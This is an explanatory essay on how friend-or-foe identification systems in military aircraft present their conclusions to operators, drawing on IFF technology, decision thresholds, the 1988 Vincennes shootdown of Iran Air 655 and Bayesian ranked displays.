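# AI friend-or-foe identification in military aircraft: lock, warn, rank or show raw data

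## How aircraft are identified, and four ways a machine can report its answer

Identification friend or foe (IFF) uses radio to find out whether a detected aircraft belongs to one's own side. A radar station, ship or fighter sends a coded question, and a device called a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. Armed forces have relied on IFF since the Second World War, when radar began to detect aircraft at night, through cloud and far beyond eyesight, but operators could not tell from a blip on the screen whose aircraft it was.

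Besides IFF, crews draw on radar echoes, radio emissions, flight rules and reports from other units. The US military calls the whole process combat identification, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines as characterising a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. The April 2023 edition changed one verb in that definition, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* divides combat identification into three levels: whether the aircraft is friend, foe or neutral, what type it is, and what it intends to do.

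Mistakes still happen. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because another US aircraft had targeted the jet in error, according to preliminary findings reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Mistaken fire had brought down three US jets in Kuwait that March. Two days after the F-16 went down, the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". *Avoiding Fratricide*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, a figure that covers all forces, not just aircrew. Very few of the historical cases it reviewed came from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all of them somebody wrongly decided to fire, and correct information at any step before the shot could have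 prevented it.

The form in which information reaches the operator, either a pilot or a member of an air-defence crew, matters a good deal. The operator sees a set of tracks. Each track is the system's running record of the position, speed, height and assigned identity of a detected aircraft or missile. On some systems, a computer can assign the identity by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give aircraft carriers, Patriot missile batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system as examples. They say that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but can also lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians or accidentally protect an enemy.

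### Question and reply

*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a companion chapter, describes the Mark XII, then the standard US system. An interrogator transmits a pair of pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the gap between them determines which question the transponder answers: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with two framing pulses 20.3 microseconds apart. Each of the twelve time slots between them either contains a pulse or is empty, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 possible replies, enough to show which aircraft is answering. The transponder transmits in all directions, but the interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam, so the system can attach the reply to the right track.

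Civil aviation shares these frequencies and formats. Military Mode 3 is the same as civilian Mode A, which gives air traffic controllers an airliner's code, and civilian Mode C adds the altitude. Nothing in these modes is secret, so anyone with a suitable transponder can send an airliner's code. Mode 4 is encrypted. Its interrogation signal contains up to 32 coded pulses. If the transponder finds a valid code in them, it replies with three pulses after one of sixteen possible delays; otherwise it does not reply. NATO's current airspace-control doctrine makes Mode 5, a later secure mode, the "Theatre Entry Standard".

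An enemy can trigger the transponders to locate the aircraft (exploitation), imitate a valid reply (spoofing), or jam the signals (denial). *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* suggests that the most important form of denial may be pilots turning the system off themselves. Several experienced pilots said they had turned off their Mark XII sets when they entered enemy airspace over Vietnam, because they feared that replying to a signal from either side would give them away.

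This is why IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is an enemy. A valid encrypted reply is positive evidence, since few others could have produced it. Silence could mean an enemy, a neutral aircraft, or a friend whose transponder is broken, jammed, switched off or loaded with an old code. Where one side controls the sky, most aircraft that fail to answer will be its own. *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles* (Parrish, Corns and Schreiner, 2025) quotes a US Defense Department description that gives the possible results as "friendly or unknown".

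### Evidence that the aircraft does not volunteer

A defender who wants to show that an aircraft is hostile needs evidence that the pilot has not chosen to send. The simplest method is to listen for its radio and radar transmissions. Both have characteristic frequencies and modulation, and radars also have recognisable pulse shapes and repetition rates, so a defender with a receiver can often identify the equipment on board if the pilot switches it on.

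A radar echo can reveal a jet's engine type as well as its position. Part of the radar energy that enters the air intake bounces off the spinning compressor or fan blades, whose motion slightly shifts the frequency of the echo in a pattern typical of that engine. Engineers call this jet engine modulation. It should at least separate fighters, which have small, fast fans, from transports, which have large, slow ones. But very different aircraft can use the same engine, so the method will not necessarily separate a civilian transport from a military one. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military freighter, for example, use the same Pratt & Whitney engine, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. The method also works only when the radar has the right angle on the target.

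A radar with finer resolution could in principle identify the type of airframe. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, during which light travels 300 metres, so an aircraft appears as a blob. Pulses of a few nanoseconds would resolve its separate reflecting surfaces, and a computer could compare the pattern with a catalogue. Such radars were still under development in 1993, and the catalogue was also a problem because it had to include every potentially hostile type from every possible angle.

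Correctly identifying an aircraft's type may not show which side it is on. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France fought on opposite sides but flew the same French-made aircraft. The US military services agreed that a convincing identification of an enemy would have to combine several measurements.

### Corridors, zones and other people's radars

Procedure also helps identify aircraft. Commanders assign friendly aircraft routes, heights, headings and times. An aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly, and one that doesn't may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. The strictest version is a missile engagement zone, which friendly aircraft may enter only along set corridors. Missile crews may treat anything else that enters as an enemy. Planners have to keep moving the corridors because an enemy can learn them by watching where friendly aircraft fly.

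Such rules test only whether an aircraft follows them, and a lost or damaged friendly aircraft may fail to. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that relying on procedure without positive identification means accepting more risk. They say much the same of "guilt by association", which assigns one aircraft's identity to the others flying with it. This inference is usually right, but a friendly fighter chasing an enemy aircraft can look like the enemy's wingman.

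The remaining source of identification is other units. An AWACS aircraft, which carries a large surveillance radar, can sometimes follow an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, and few people would dispute that identification. But if the aircraft flies behind a mountain, or so close to a friendly one that the radar cannot separate them, the next clear echo can't be reliably matched to the earlier track. Sharing data also spreads mistakes. *Avoiding Fratricide* gives the example of artillery, which accepts a forward observer's identification with no means of confirming it. A missile crew that receives a track already marked "hostile" can be in much the same position. The U.S. Air Force wants data links to connect all these sources without relying on any single node, and it prefers electronic methods to visual and procedural ones because they are faster and more reliable.

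### Two errors and one threshold

An identification system can make two kinds of error. A false hostile is a friendly or civilian aircraft that the system classifies as hostile, and a missed hostile is a hostile aircraft that it classifies as friendly or civilian.

Suppose a computer scores each track from 0 to 100 according to how strongly the evidence points to an enemy. Ten aircraft are in the air. Six are friendly or civilian and score 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 65; four are hostile and score 40, 60, 80 and 95. The threshold is the score at which the system declares a track hostile. With a threshold of 70, it correctly declares two tracks hostile but misses the other two enemies. At 55, it catches one more enemy but also wrongly declares the non-hostile aircraft at 65. At 35, it catches all four enemies but wrongly declares two non-hostile aircraft. No threshold eliminates both errors, because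 the two groups' scores overlap. Better evidence would separate the scores, while moving the threshold only shifts the risk between aircraft that might be wrongly declared hostile and people whom a missed enemy might attack.

Where it ought to sit depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, given all the evidence, including how common hostile aircraft are in the area. Let *F* be the cost of attacking a friend or civilian and *M* the cost of letting an enemy through. Treating the track as hostile has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and treating it as friendly has an expected cost of *pM*. The first is smaller when

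*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If letting an enemy through and hitting a friend are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It drops to 0.1 if letting an enemy through is nine times as bad, and rises to 0.9 if hitting a friend is nine times as bad.

Pilots don't do this calculation in the cockpit, but rules of engagement (the orders that say when a force may fire) follow the same logic. *Avoiding Fratricide* compares two cases. An aircraft carrier is a single, extremely valuable target that one attacker can disable. In wartime, therefore, the US Navy's rule was to treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it proved itself friendly or at least unthreatening. NATO's planned defence of Europe spread many layers of fighters and missiles over a wide area, so an intruder that got past one layer would meet the next. Defenders there assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive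 evidence against it. Shooting down a friend was equally harmful in both cases, and only *M* differed. The two rules also call for different equipment. The carrier needs good ways to prove that an aircraft is friendly, which IFF provides, while the area defender has more use for methods that can recognise foes.

US commanders used the extreme setting throughout the 1991 Gulf War, ordering Patriot batteries not to fire at aircraft at all. No ground-based weapon shot down a friendly aircraft, even though friendly pilots repeatedly strayed into the Army's air-defence areas, but Patriot also contributed essentially nothing to defence against aircraft. Commanders facing a mass raid, perhaps with nuclear or chemical weapons on board, might instead accept weaker identifications so that no attacker gets through.

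### A large, slow aircraft with a civilian code

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in the middle of the scale. A system detects a large, slow aircraft that identifies itself as civilian but seems to be on a hostile approach. The adversary is known for spoofing transponders, and there is little time to decide.

None of the methods above establishes the aircraft's identity. Anyone can send the civilian code. Engine modulation could show that the aircraft is not a fighter, which its size and speed already suggest, but it might not distinguish an airliner from a military transport. The approach looks wrong, but it would also look wrong if the crew were lost. An unbroken radar track back to the departure airfield would help a great deal, if another unit happened to have one.

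The paper gives four ways in which the system can present the case to its user:

1. It declares that it has identified the aircraft as hostile, and provides a lock.
2. It declares the aircraft friendly, and opens a channel to warn.
3. It presents a set of ranked recommendations and provides a set of options.
4. It simply displays the raw information.

The four options differ in content as well as format. A lock and a warning rest on opposite verdicts, and one system could produce either, depending on which side of the threshold the track falls. A ranking shows both verdicts with one placed first, while the raw display gives no verdict.

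Feldman and colleagues contrast this with a simpler situation, in which a missile signals that it has a lock and the pilot knows exactly what pulling the trigger will do. If something goes wrong there, the fault is the pilot's. In an ambiguous identification the data behind the answer are in the system's possession, and the user may have little besides the answer. (The authors doubt the ranked list in particular, because users who keep finding the right option at the top will stop reading the rest.)

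In the narrow sense, "lock" means that the system declares a track hostile and holds a weapon's guidance on it, but a person must still fire. If the system also fires, it is called automatic engagement. US doctrine separates the corresponding permissions. Under the rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, authority to identify a track does not include authority to commit a weapon, for example by ordering a missile unit to track and target the aircraft. Authority to commit does not include permission to engage, and even a unit that holds both powers must decide separately to engage. Feldman and colleagues discuss their four options under the heading of human-in-the-loop systems, so they presumably use "lock" in the narrow sense.

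The word "warn" is also ambiguous, because the paper does not say who is warned. "Open a channel" suggests a radio call to the approaching aircraft. Such a call can produce new evidence, because an airliner's crew may answer or turn away. But it takes time, depends on the crew listening on that frequency, and can reveal to a real attacker that the defenders have seen it. A warning can also be an alert to the operator that the target may be friendly or civilian. This needs no cooperation from the aircraft, but it only draws attention to evidence the system already has.

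### How far the machine goes

A framework from human factors research helps to compare these designs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others. The four options, with their variants, fit these stages as follows.

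| Design | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data display | Machine | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Alert to the operator | Machine | Machine | Operator | Operator |
| Ranked identities | Machine | Machine ranks, operator judges | Operator | Operator |
| Ranked responses | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, operator picks | Operator |
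| Call to the aircraft | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine opens the channel |
| Lock | Machine | Machine | Machine selects the target, operator decides whether to fire | Machine aims, operator fires |
| Automatic engagement | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Some of these cells are approximate. Even a raw display involves analysis, because the computer has already turned a series of echoes into a track with a speed and a heading. If it joins two aircraft into one track, the operator will see a clear but wrong picture. Ranked recommendations take up two rows because a list of identities ("airliner, military transport, bomber") leaves the operator to work out what to do, while a list of responses does part of that work too. The amount a design automates also doesn't determine how much harm it can do. The call to the aircraft runs through all four stages, further than a ranked list,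 but a mistaken call does far less harm than a mistaken shot.

In designs that end in a shot, a human "in the loop" must approve before the system fires, while a system with a human "on the loop" fires unless that person stops it. Feldman and colleagues use "on the loop" more loosely, for systems whose users have less contact with them in real time and do much of their work offline, in training and simulation. They foresee later weapons for which people only set limits of time and place in advance, and eventually a stage at which people only work out afterwards what happened. They expect competition over speed to push armed forces in this direction unless treaties stop it.

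The difference between having an operator in the loop and on the loop is clearest when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, overload or lack of time. With the operator in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire, so an enemy aircraft can keep approaching and may kill the defenders. With the operator on the loop, the weapon fires, and may kill people in an aircraft that the system wrongly identified as hostile.

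## The case for showing raw data

Feldman and colleagues list the raw data display, which shows measurements such as height and speed but no verdict, without arguing for it. The main argument for it comes from their account of trust, since operators who never receive a verdict can't get into the habit of accepting one. In that account, people who use an automated system every day gradually come to rely on it, until they hand over responsibility and turn their attention to something else. Feldman and colleagues think we should generally assume that any handover is total once it begins.

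A wrong label also affects how people read later data. If the screen labels a track "fighter", a slight turn looks like the start of an attack, even though the pilot might just be following an airway. Psychologists call this anchoring. Without the label, the operator can weigh the turn together with facts that the machine may not have, such as that an airliner leaves the same airport every Sunday morning.

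Feldman and colleagues warn that an enemy can study a classifier in advance and find small changes that make it give the wrong answer. For instance, a person can fool one image classifier by wearing a picture. A raw display has no classifier to fool, though an enemy can still falsify the measurements.

Separate judgments also let crews check each other. Suppose two crews watch the same aircraft and each misidentifies one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one aircraft in a hundred. If both accept a label from the same machine, both will be wrong whenever the label is wrong.

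The US Navy's Aegis combat system worked roughly on this principle in 1988. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this was still a matter for human judgment. He saw its strengths as its long-range radar, its speed, its ability to follow many tracks at once and the way its displays combined the data. His remarks appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which deals with a crew that shot down an airliner despite having accurate data about it.

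### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Airbus A300 was flying to Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a route that took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

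The crew had three kinds of display. Four 42-inch-square screens showed tracks as symbols with lines for speed and direction. Operators could attach a typed label to a track, but the screens could not show its current height. For that, an officer had to check a console read-out, which listed the numbers for one selected track. A separate device, the remote control indicator, showed transponder replies from whatever range the operator had set, and did not always match them to a track.

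Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had analysts extract the data from the ship's tapes and compared them with the crew's testimony.

| Time (UTC) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter |
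| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Vincennes tells its commander that an F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain, William Rogers, decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, reports of falling height begin to reach Rogers |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship; several operators later recall a height of 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

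The recorded height rose steadily from take-off until the first missile hit at 13,500 feet. Yet the ship's report after the engagement gave 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots instead of the recorded speed of about 380. Fogarty concluded that one operator's memory of 7,800 feet was a real reading from the wrong moment. The aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts how Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor.

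The transponder error had a different cause. The airliner sent a civilian Mode 3 code, 6760, throughout the flight, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with the military Mode 2. But about three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor saw Mode 2 code 1100 on the remote control indicator, and US intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship with the aircraft, but the indicator was still set to receive replies from the range of the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far over the sea, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship.

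This complicates the case for raw data. The remote control indicator showed less processed data than the other displays, and it produced the false clue. The Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only the civilian code.

### How the crew misread correct data

Crowe found the reports of falling altitude the most puzzling mistake. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates over an internal voice circuit and whose own read-out would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and the investigation called what may have happened "scenario fulfillment". Someone already certain that an F-14 is coming in to attack may disregard data that contradict that belief and misperceive other data so that they fit it.

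The crew had several reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had just moved some to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle that April. The year before, Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 of its crew. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones.

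The operator is supposed to add background knowledge of this kind to the machine's data. On Vincennes most of it was misleading, and the crew missed the most useful piece, the flight's entry in the airline schedule. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, reports that a sailor looked for the entry and did not find it, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the aircraft had left late.

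The crew was also in the middle of a battle. At 06:50 a round jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The lights in the large screens flickered, and so many people were using the main voice circuit that the crew had to switch between two. Towards the end the tactical information coordinator was reportedly yelling. Rogers had his own screen set to the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the possible air threat.

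Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the false height reports. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for height, or may have swapped the two numbers. They would have been easy to confuse because the aircraft was at a little over 12,000 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away. A listener who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have pictured a dive.

Neither explanation accounts for why nobody caught the error. Rogers's main adviser on air defence had a console read-out in front of him, and a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser later testified that the data meant nothing to him at that point, because he was reacting to people he knew and considered reliable. Rogers in turn relied on the adviser and did not normally use his own read-out. Raw data can only correct people who look at them, and Rogers instead received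 a verdict, from colleagues rather than a computer. One operator had typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screen, adding the label that a raw display leaves out.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft and also heard that it was an F-14. Its captain, David Carlson, pointed the ship's missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but nothing happened. The aircraft was climbing gradually and giving off no F-14 radar signals, so, according to Cox, Carlson judged it to be an airliner. The investigation records a slightly weaker judgment, that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to Sides.

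Carlson's conclusion aboard Sides is the best evidence in the incident for letting people judge the data for themselves. His task was easier, since Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it. But the two crews had reached different conclusions, and the second crew is supposed to object when that happens. Carlson didn't, because he assumed that the Vincennes crew, with their more advanced radar, had a better picture than he did.

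### Radio calls that nobody answered

The crew of Vincennes tried to get more evidence by calling the aircraft. Counts of the calls differ slightly. UPI (1988) reported that investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted seven on the military distress frequency, 243 megahertz, and four on the international civilian one, 121.5 megahertz. The airliner had no equipment for 243 megahertz, so the airliner's crew could have heard at most four calls, three from Vincennes and one from Sides.

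Iran Air told its pilots to monitor 121.5 megahertz at all times over the Gulf. ICAO's investigators thought that the crew either had not yet tuned in or did not realise that the calls were meant for them. The second explanation is quite likely, given how the calls were worded. The first call on the civilian frequency addressed an "unknown aircraft" and gave its course, speed and coordinates, but no flight number or transponder code. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that only one request was specifically coded for the airliner. This was apparently the last call on that frequency, in which Sides mentioned code 6760. The calls on the military frequency changed from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to "Iranian fighter" and then "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot would have had little reason to answer those, even with a radio that could receive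 them.

The pilots were also busy talking to controllers. Iran's 1990 pleading at the International Court of Justice lists a call to Bandar Abbas at 06:49:18, an exchange with Tehran that began at 06:51:04, and a position report to Bandar Abbas at 06:54:00. The crew signed off with "thank you, good day" at 06:54:11, and the missiles left the ship 11 seconds later. Anyone on Vincennes who heard these conversations would have known what the aircraft was. ICAO found that the ship had no means of hearing them, while Iran argued that US forces must have been listening. In Fogarty's view, US ships had too few radios of the right type to monitor both the distress frequency and air traffic control properly.

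Rogers listed the lack of an answer among his reasons for firing. He was right that no one had answered, but this was weak evidence of hostility, because radio silence, like transponder silence, has several innocent explanations. Neither the tapes nor the displays could show whether the pilots had heard anything.

### A better display of the same data

Defenders of raw data can reply that the crew got a poor version of it. Altitude was the most useful number in the last minute, and the large screens could not show it. The console gave only the current altitude, so an officer had to compare it with the previous one from memory, in the middle of a gun battle, to see that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe and the Secretary of Defense had a similar impression after visiting a mock-up of the system. Crowe wrote that the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest without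 looking back and forth between displays.

The proposed changes were modest. Fogarty wanted an option to show height on the large screen, and Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". A small graph would be even better, because a line rising from 2,500 to almost 13,000 feet is hard to mistake for a dive. Fogarty also asked the Navy to look into making the remote control indicator follow the selected track automatically, which would have kept it from picking up signals from the airport after the airliner had left.

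The map also needed improvement, because the large screen showed the 20-nautical-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was 3.37 nautical miles from the centreline, well inside the airway, but Rogers found this suspicious because he believed that airliners normally stayed on the line. If the screen had shown both edges of the airway, he could have seen that the aircraft was where it was supposed to be. Like the other changes, this one does not require the system to identify the aircraft.

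The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much they would have helped. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also pointed out that the track already had the label "unidentified, assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

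Crowe's point is serious. The data did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. The radar could not show its size, the ship's receivers had not picked up its weather radar, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and airline routes. When the rule is to treat an approaching aircraft as hostile until evidence shows otherwise, a clearer display helps only if it can supply that evidence. Still, Fogarty considered height one of the most useful signs of peaceful intent in the Gulf, and this aircraft was climbing in an airway and transmitting a civilian code. A display that made this obvious would at least have given the officer who called out "possible" airliner evidence to point to. It seems fair to blame the layout for much of the error, but not for the adviser's failure to look at a number that was in front of him.

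### No display is wholly raw

Even the best of these displays would show heavily processed data. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators* (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021), a study done with the Swedish manufacturer Saab, describes the first steps on board a radar surveillance aircraft. Software separates echoes of real targets from those of terrain, waves and birds, and displays the targets as small dots called plots, which it then joins into tracks. If the software removes a real aircraft as clutter, the operator will see empty sky rather than a doubtful track.

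Track numbers may also have caused trouble on Vincennes. The ship first gave the airliner the number 4474, and the system later changed it to 4131, the number that Sides was using. In Cox's account, Rogers then asked about 4474 and was told, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots, but by then the number belonged to a US Navy jet coming in to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The U.S. Department of Defense concluded that no track mix-up had occurred, on the grounds that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131, but that does not settle what happened with 4474. The investigation's timeline shows an operator selecting track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the airliner. If Cox is right, somebody read the data correctly but for the wrong aircraft, because 4474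 no longer referred to the airliner.

Modern fighters process far more before the pilot sees anything. The F-35 has five sensor systems and also receives data from other aircraft. In *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (2018), Lockheed Martin engineers Lemons, Carrington and colleagues explain that the jet's fusion software determines whether each new measurement belongs to an existing track or a new one, then estimates the object's position, speed and identity. The identity estimate covers the aircraft's side, class and type, with a level of confidence. Another function checks whether the evidence meets the rules for declaring an identity, which the pilot can program.

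The engineers increased the processing of data to return the pilot to the "role of tactician", an aim that might also seem to favour raw data. Pilots of earlier fighters spent precious minutes adjusting radar settings and watching several displays to run a single interception. In a single-seat aircraft nobody else can do that work, and showing every detection separately would fill the screen with duplicates. Engineers spent part of the last stages of the F-35's development dealing with such clutter.

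Designers could hide the F-35's identity estimate and show only the measurements and the uncertainty of each. The software would still determine much of what the pilot sees next, because about once a second it checks which tracks lack accurate or complete data and uses the result to schedule the sensors.

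## The case for ranked recommendations

The F-35's software already has to estimate what each aircraft is, if only to decide where to point the sensors next. A ranked display shows the pilot that estimate and the alternatives. A lock would hide the alternatives, and a raw display would leave the pilot to estimate the probabilities alone.

People under pressure are not good at keeping alternatives in mind. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarises several studies of US Navy personnel experienced in air defence at sea. Participants first guessed the type of aircraft, then checked the clues, in a fairly fixed order, against what they expected of that type. When a clue didn't fit, the researchers found no sign that anyone switched to a different guess. In about 36% of such cases, participants explained the clue in a way that fitted their original guess. The crew of Vincennes seem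 to have done much the same with the aircraft they took for an F-14. A ranked list keeps the other possible identities on the screen after the crew has stopped thinking about them, though it can't force anyone to reconsider.

Crews also have many clues to combine. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) lists about twelve variables that a crew would use to judge one aircraft if it had them all. Most are ambiguous. Crews generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet more suspicious, but many aircraft fly in between. Hostile and harmless aircraft can carry the same radars. A low aircraft that slows down might be preparing to fire, or it might be slowing for another reason. Two or three such clues are rarely enough to identify an aircraft, and a crew may have several aircraft to judge at once. Computers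 are good at combining a dozen weak clues for each one.

### How a computer puts the identities in order

Bayes' rule gives a way to rank the possibilities for the aircraft in Feldman and colleagues' case, which sends a civilian code on a seemingly hostile approach. It combines how common each kind of aircraft is with how well each would explain the evidence:

P(identity | reply, path) = P(identity) × P(reply | identity) × P(path | identity) ÷ *T*

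The vertical bar means "given". P(identity) is the prior, the probability before any evidence about this particular aircraft; for hostile aircraft, it is the base rate. *T* is the sum of the three-part product over all identities, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The numbers in the following table are illustrative and don't come from any real airspace.

| Identity | Prior | Chance of a civilian reply | Chance of this approach path | Product | Result |
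|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.0441 | 87% |
| Friendly military | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0016 | 3% |
| Hostile | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0048 | 10% |

A hostile aircraft is sixteen times as likely as a civilian one to fly this path (0.80 against 0.05). But civilian aircraft are 45 times as common and about three times as likely to send a civilian reply, so "civilian" stays at the top of the ranking by a wide margin.

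Now suppose the aircraft behaves the same way, but an intelligence officer expects an attack and raises the prior for hostile aircraft to 0.10, which lowers the civilian prior to 0.82. The officer also believes the enemy has become much better at spoofing, so that 95% of hostile aircraft would send a civilian reply instead of 30%.

| Assumptions | Civilian | Friendly military | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
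| Original | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| More hostile aircraft | 61% | 2% | 36% |
| More spoofing | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| Both | 34% | 1% | 65% |

Neither change alone reverses the order, but together they put "hostile" first. The sensor readings are the same in all four rows, so "hostile" moved to the top only because of two guesses that somebody entered beforehand. An operator who sees 65% on the screen could easily mistake it for a sensor finding.

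Guesses about priors are hard to avoid. Smith and Marshall, in *Applying Hybrid Models*, a work on decision aids for air defence, list incomplete knowledge of the relevant priors among the reasons why a complete analysis of any situation is nearly impossible. Hostile aircraft are rare in most places, and an enemy chooses when to attack partly based on when the defenders don't expect it, so last month's traffic is a poor guide to when an attack will come.

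The probability that a civilian aircraft would take this path is also a judgment. Suppose the ship is under an airway, so that 20% of civilian aircraft would approach this way rather than 5%. "Civilian" then ranks first again, at 67% against 32% for "hostile", even with both of the officer's pessimistic assumptions. A computer programmed with the Vincennes captain's mistaken belief about airways would have made the same mistake, but expressed it as a precise probability.

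Multiplying the chances together also assumes that the clues are independent once we know the aircraft's identity. They may not be, because an enemy who copies an airliner's code will probably try to fly like an airliner too. In that case, fewer hostile aircraft would combine a civilian reply with an attacking path than the multiplication implies, and 65% would be too high.

A list of responses can have a different order from a list of identities, even when both use the same probabilities. In the original example, the aircraft has about a 10% chance of being hostile. If letting an enemy through is twenty times as bad as attacking a friend or civilian, the threshold for treating a track as hostile is 1/21, or roughly 5%. The identity list would therefore put "civilian" first, while the response list would put a defensive action first. Both lists would be correct, but an operator who sees only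 the response may wrongly conclude that the system rated the aircraft as more likely to be an enemy than an airliner.

### Four ways to show the same calculation

The simplest display shows one suggested identity. It is quick to read, but it looks the same whether the probability is 87% or 51%. In the example, it would change from "civilian" to "hostile" without showing that the answer had been close or that it depended on somebody's judgment about enemy spoofing.

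A full list with probabilities shows how close the answer was, but the numbers look more exact than they are. Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they had less confidence in a numerical threat rating for this reason, and that "high", "medium" and "low" would be enough. The researchers recommended a graphic with those words instead of a percentage. This seems sensible where the priors are guesses, but with only three levels an operator can't tell whether "medium" is about to become "high".

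The system could instead show the identities it has not yet ruled out, in no particular order. For example, it could take the most probable identities until their total reaches 95%, and drop the rest. In the original example this leaves civilian and hostile, which total about 97%. With both pessimistic assumptions it leaves the same two, at about 99%. The display therefore stays the same while the top of the ranked list flips, which is an advantage if nobody trusts the priors. The operator also has no first item to accept out of habit. But a captain who has one minute left already knows that the aircraft is either an airliner or an enemy. The set is more useful earlier, when there is still time to look for evidence that would eliminate one of them.

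The remaining form lists the evidence for and against each identity. Here the civilian reply would count for "civilian" and the approach path against it, and the entry for "hostile" would include the assumption that the enemy can send this code. An operator who knows that an airway runs overhead can see which item is wrong and discount it. The other displays don't allow this because they show only the total, though they are quicker to read.

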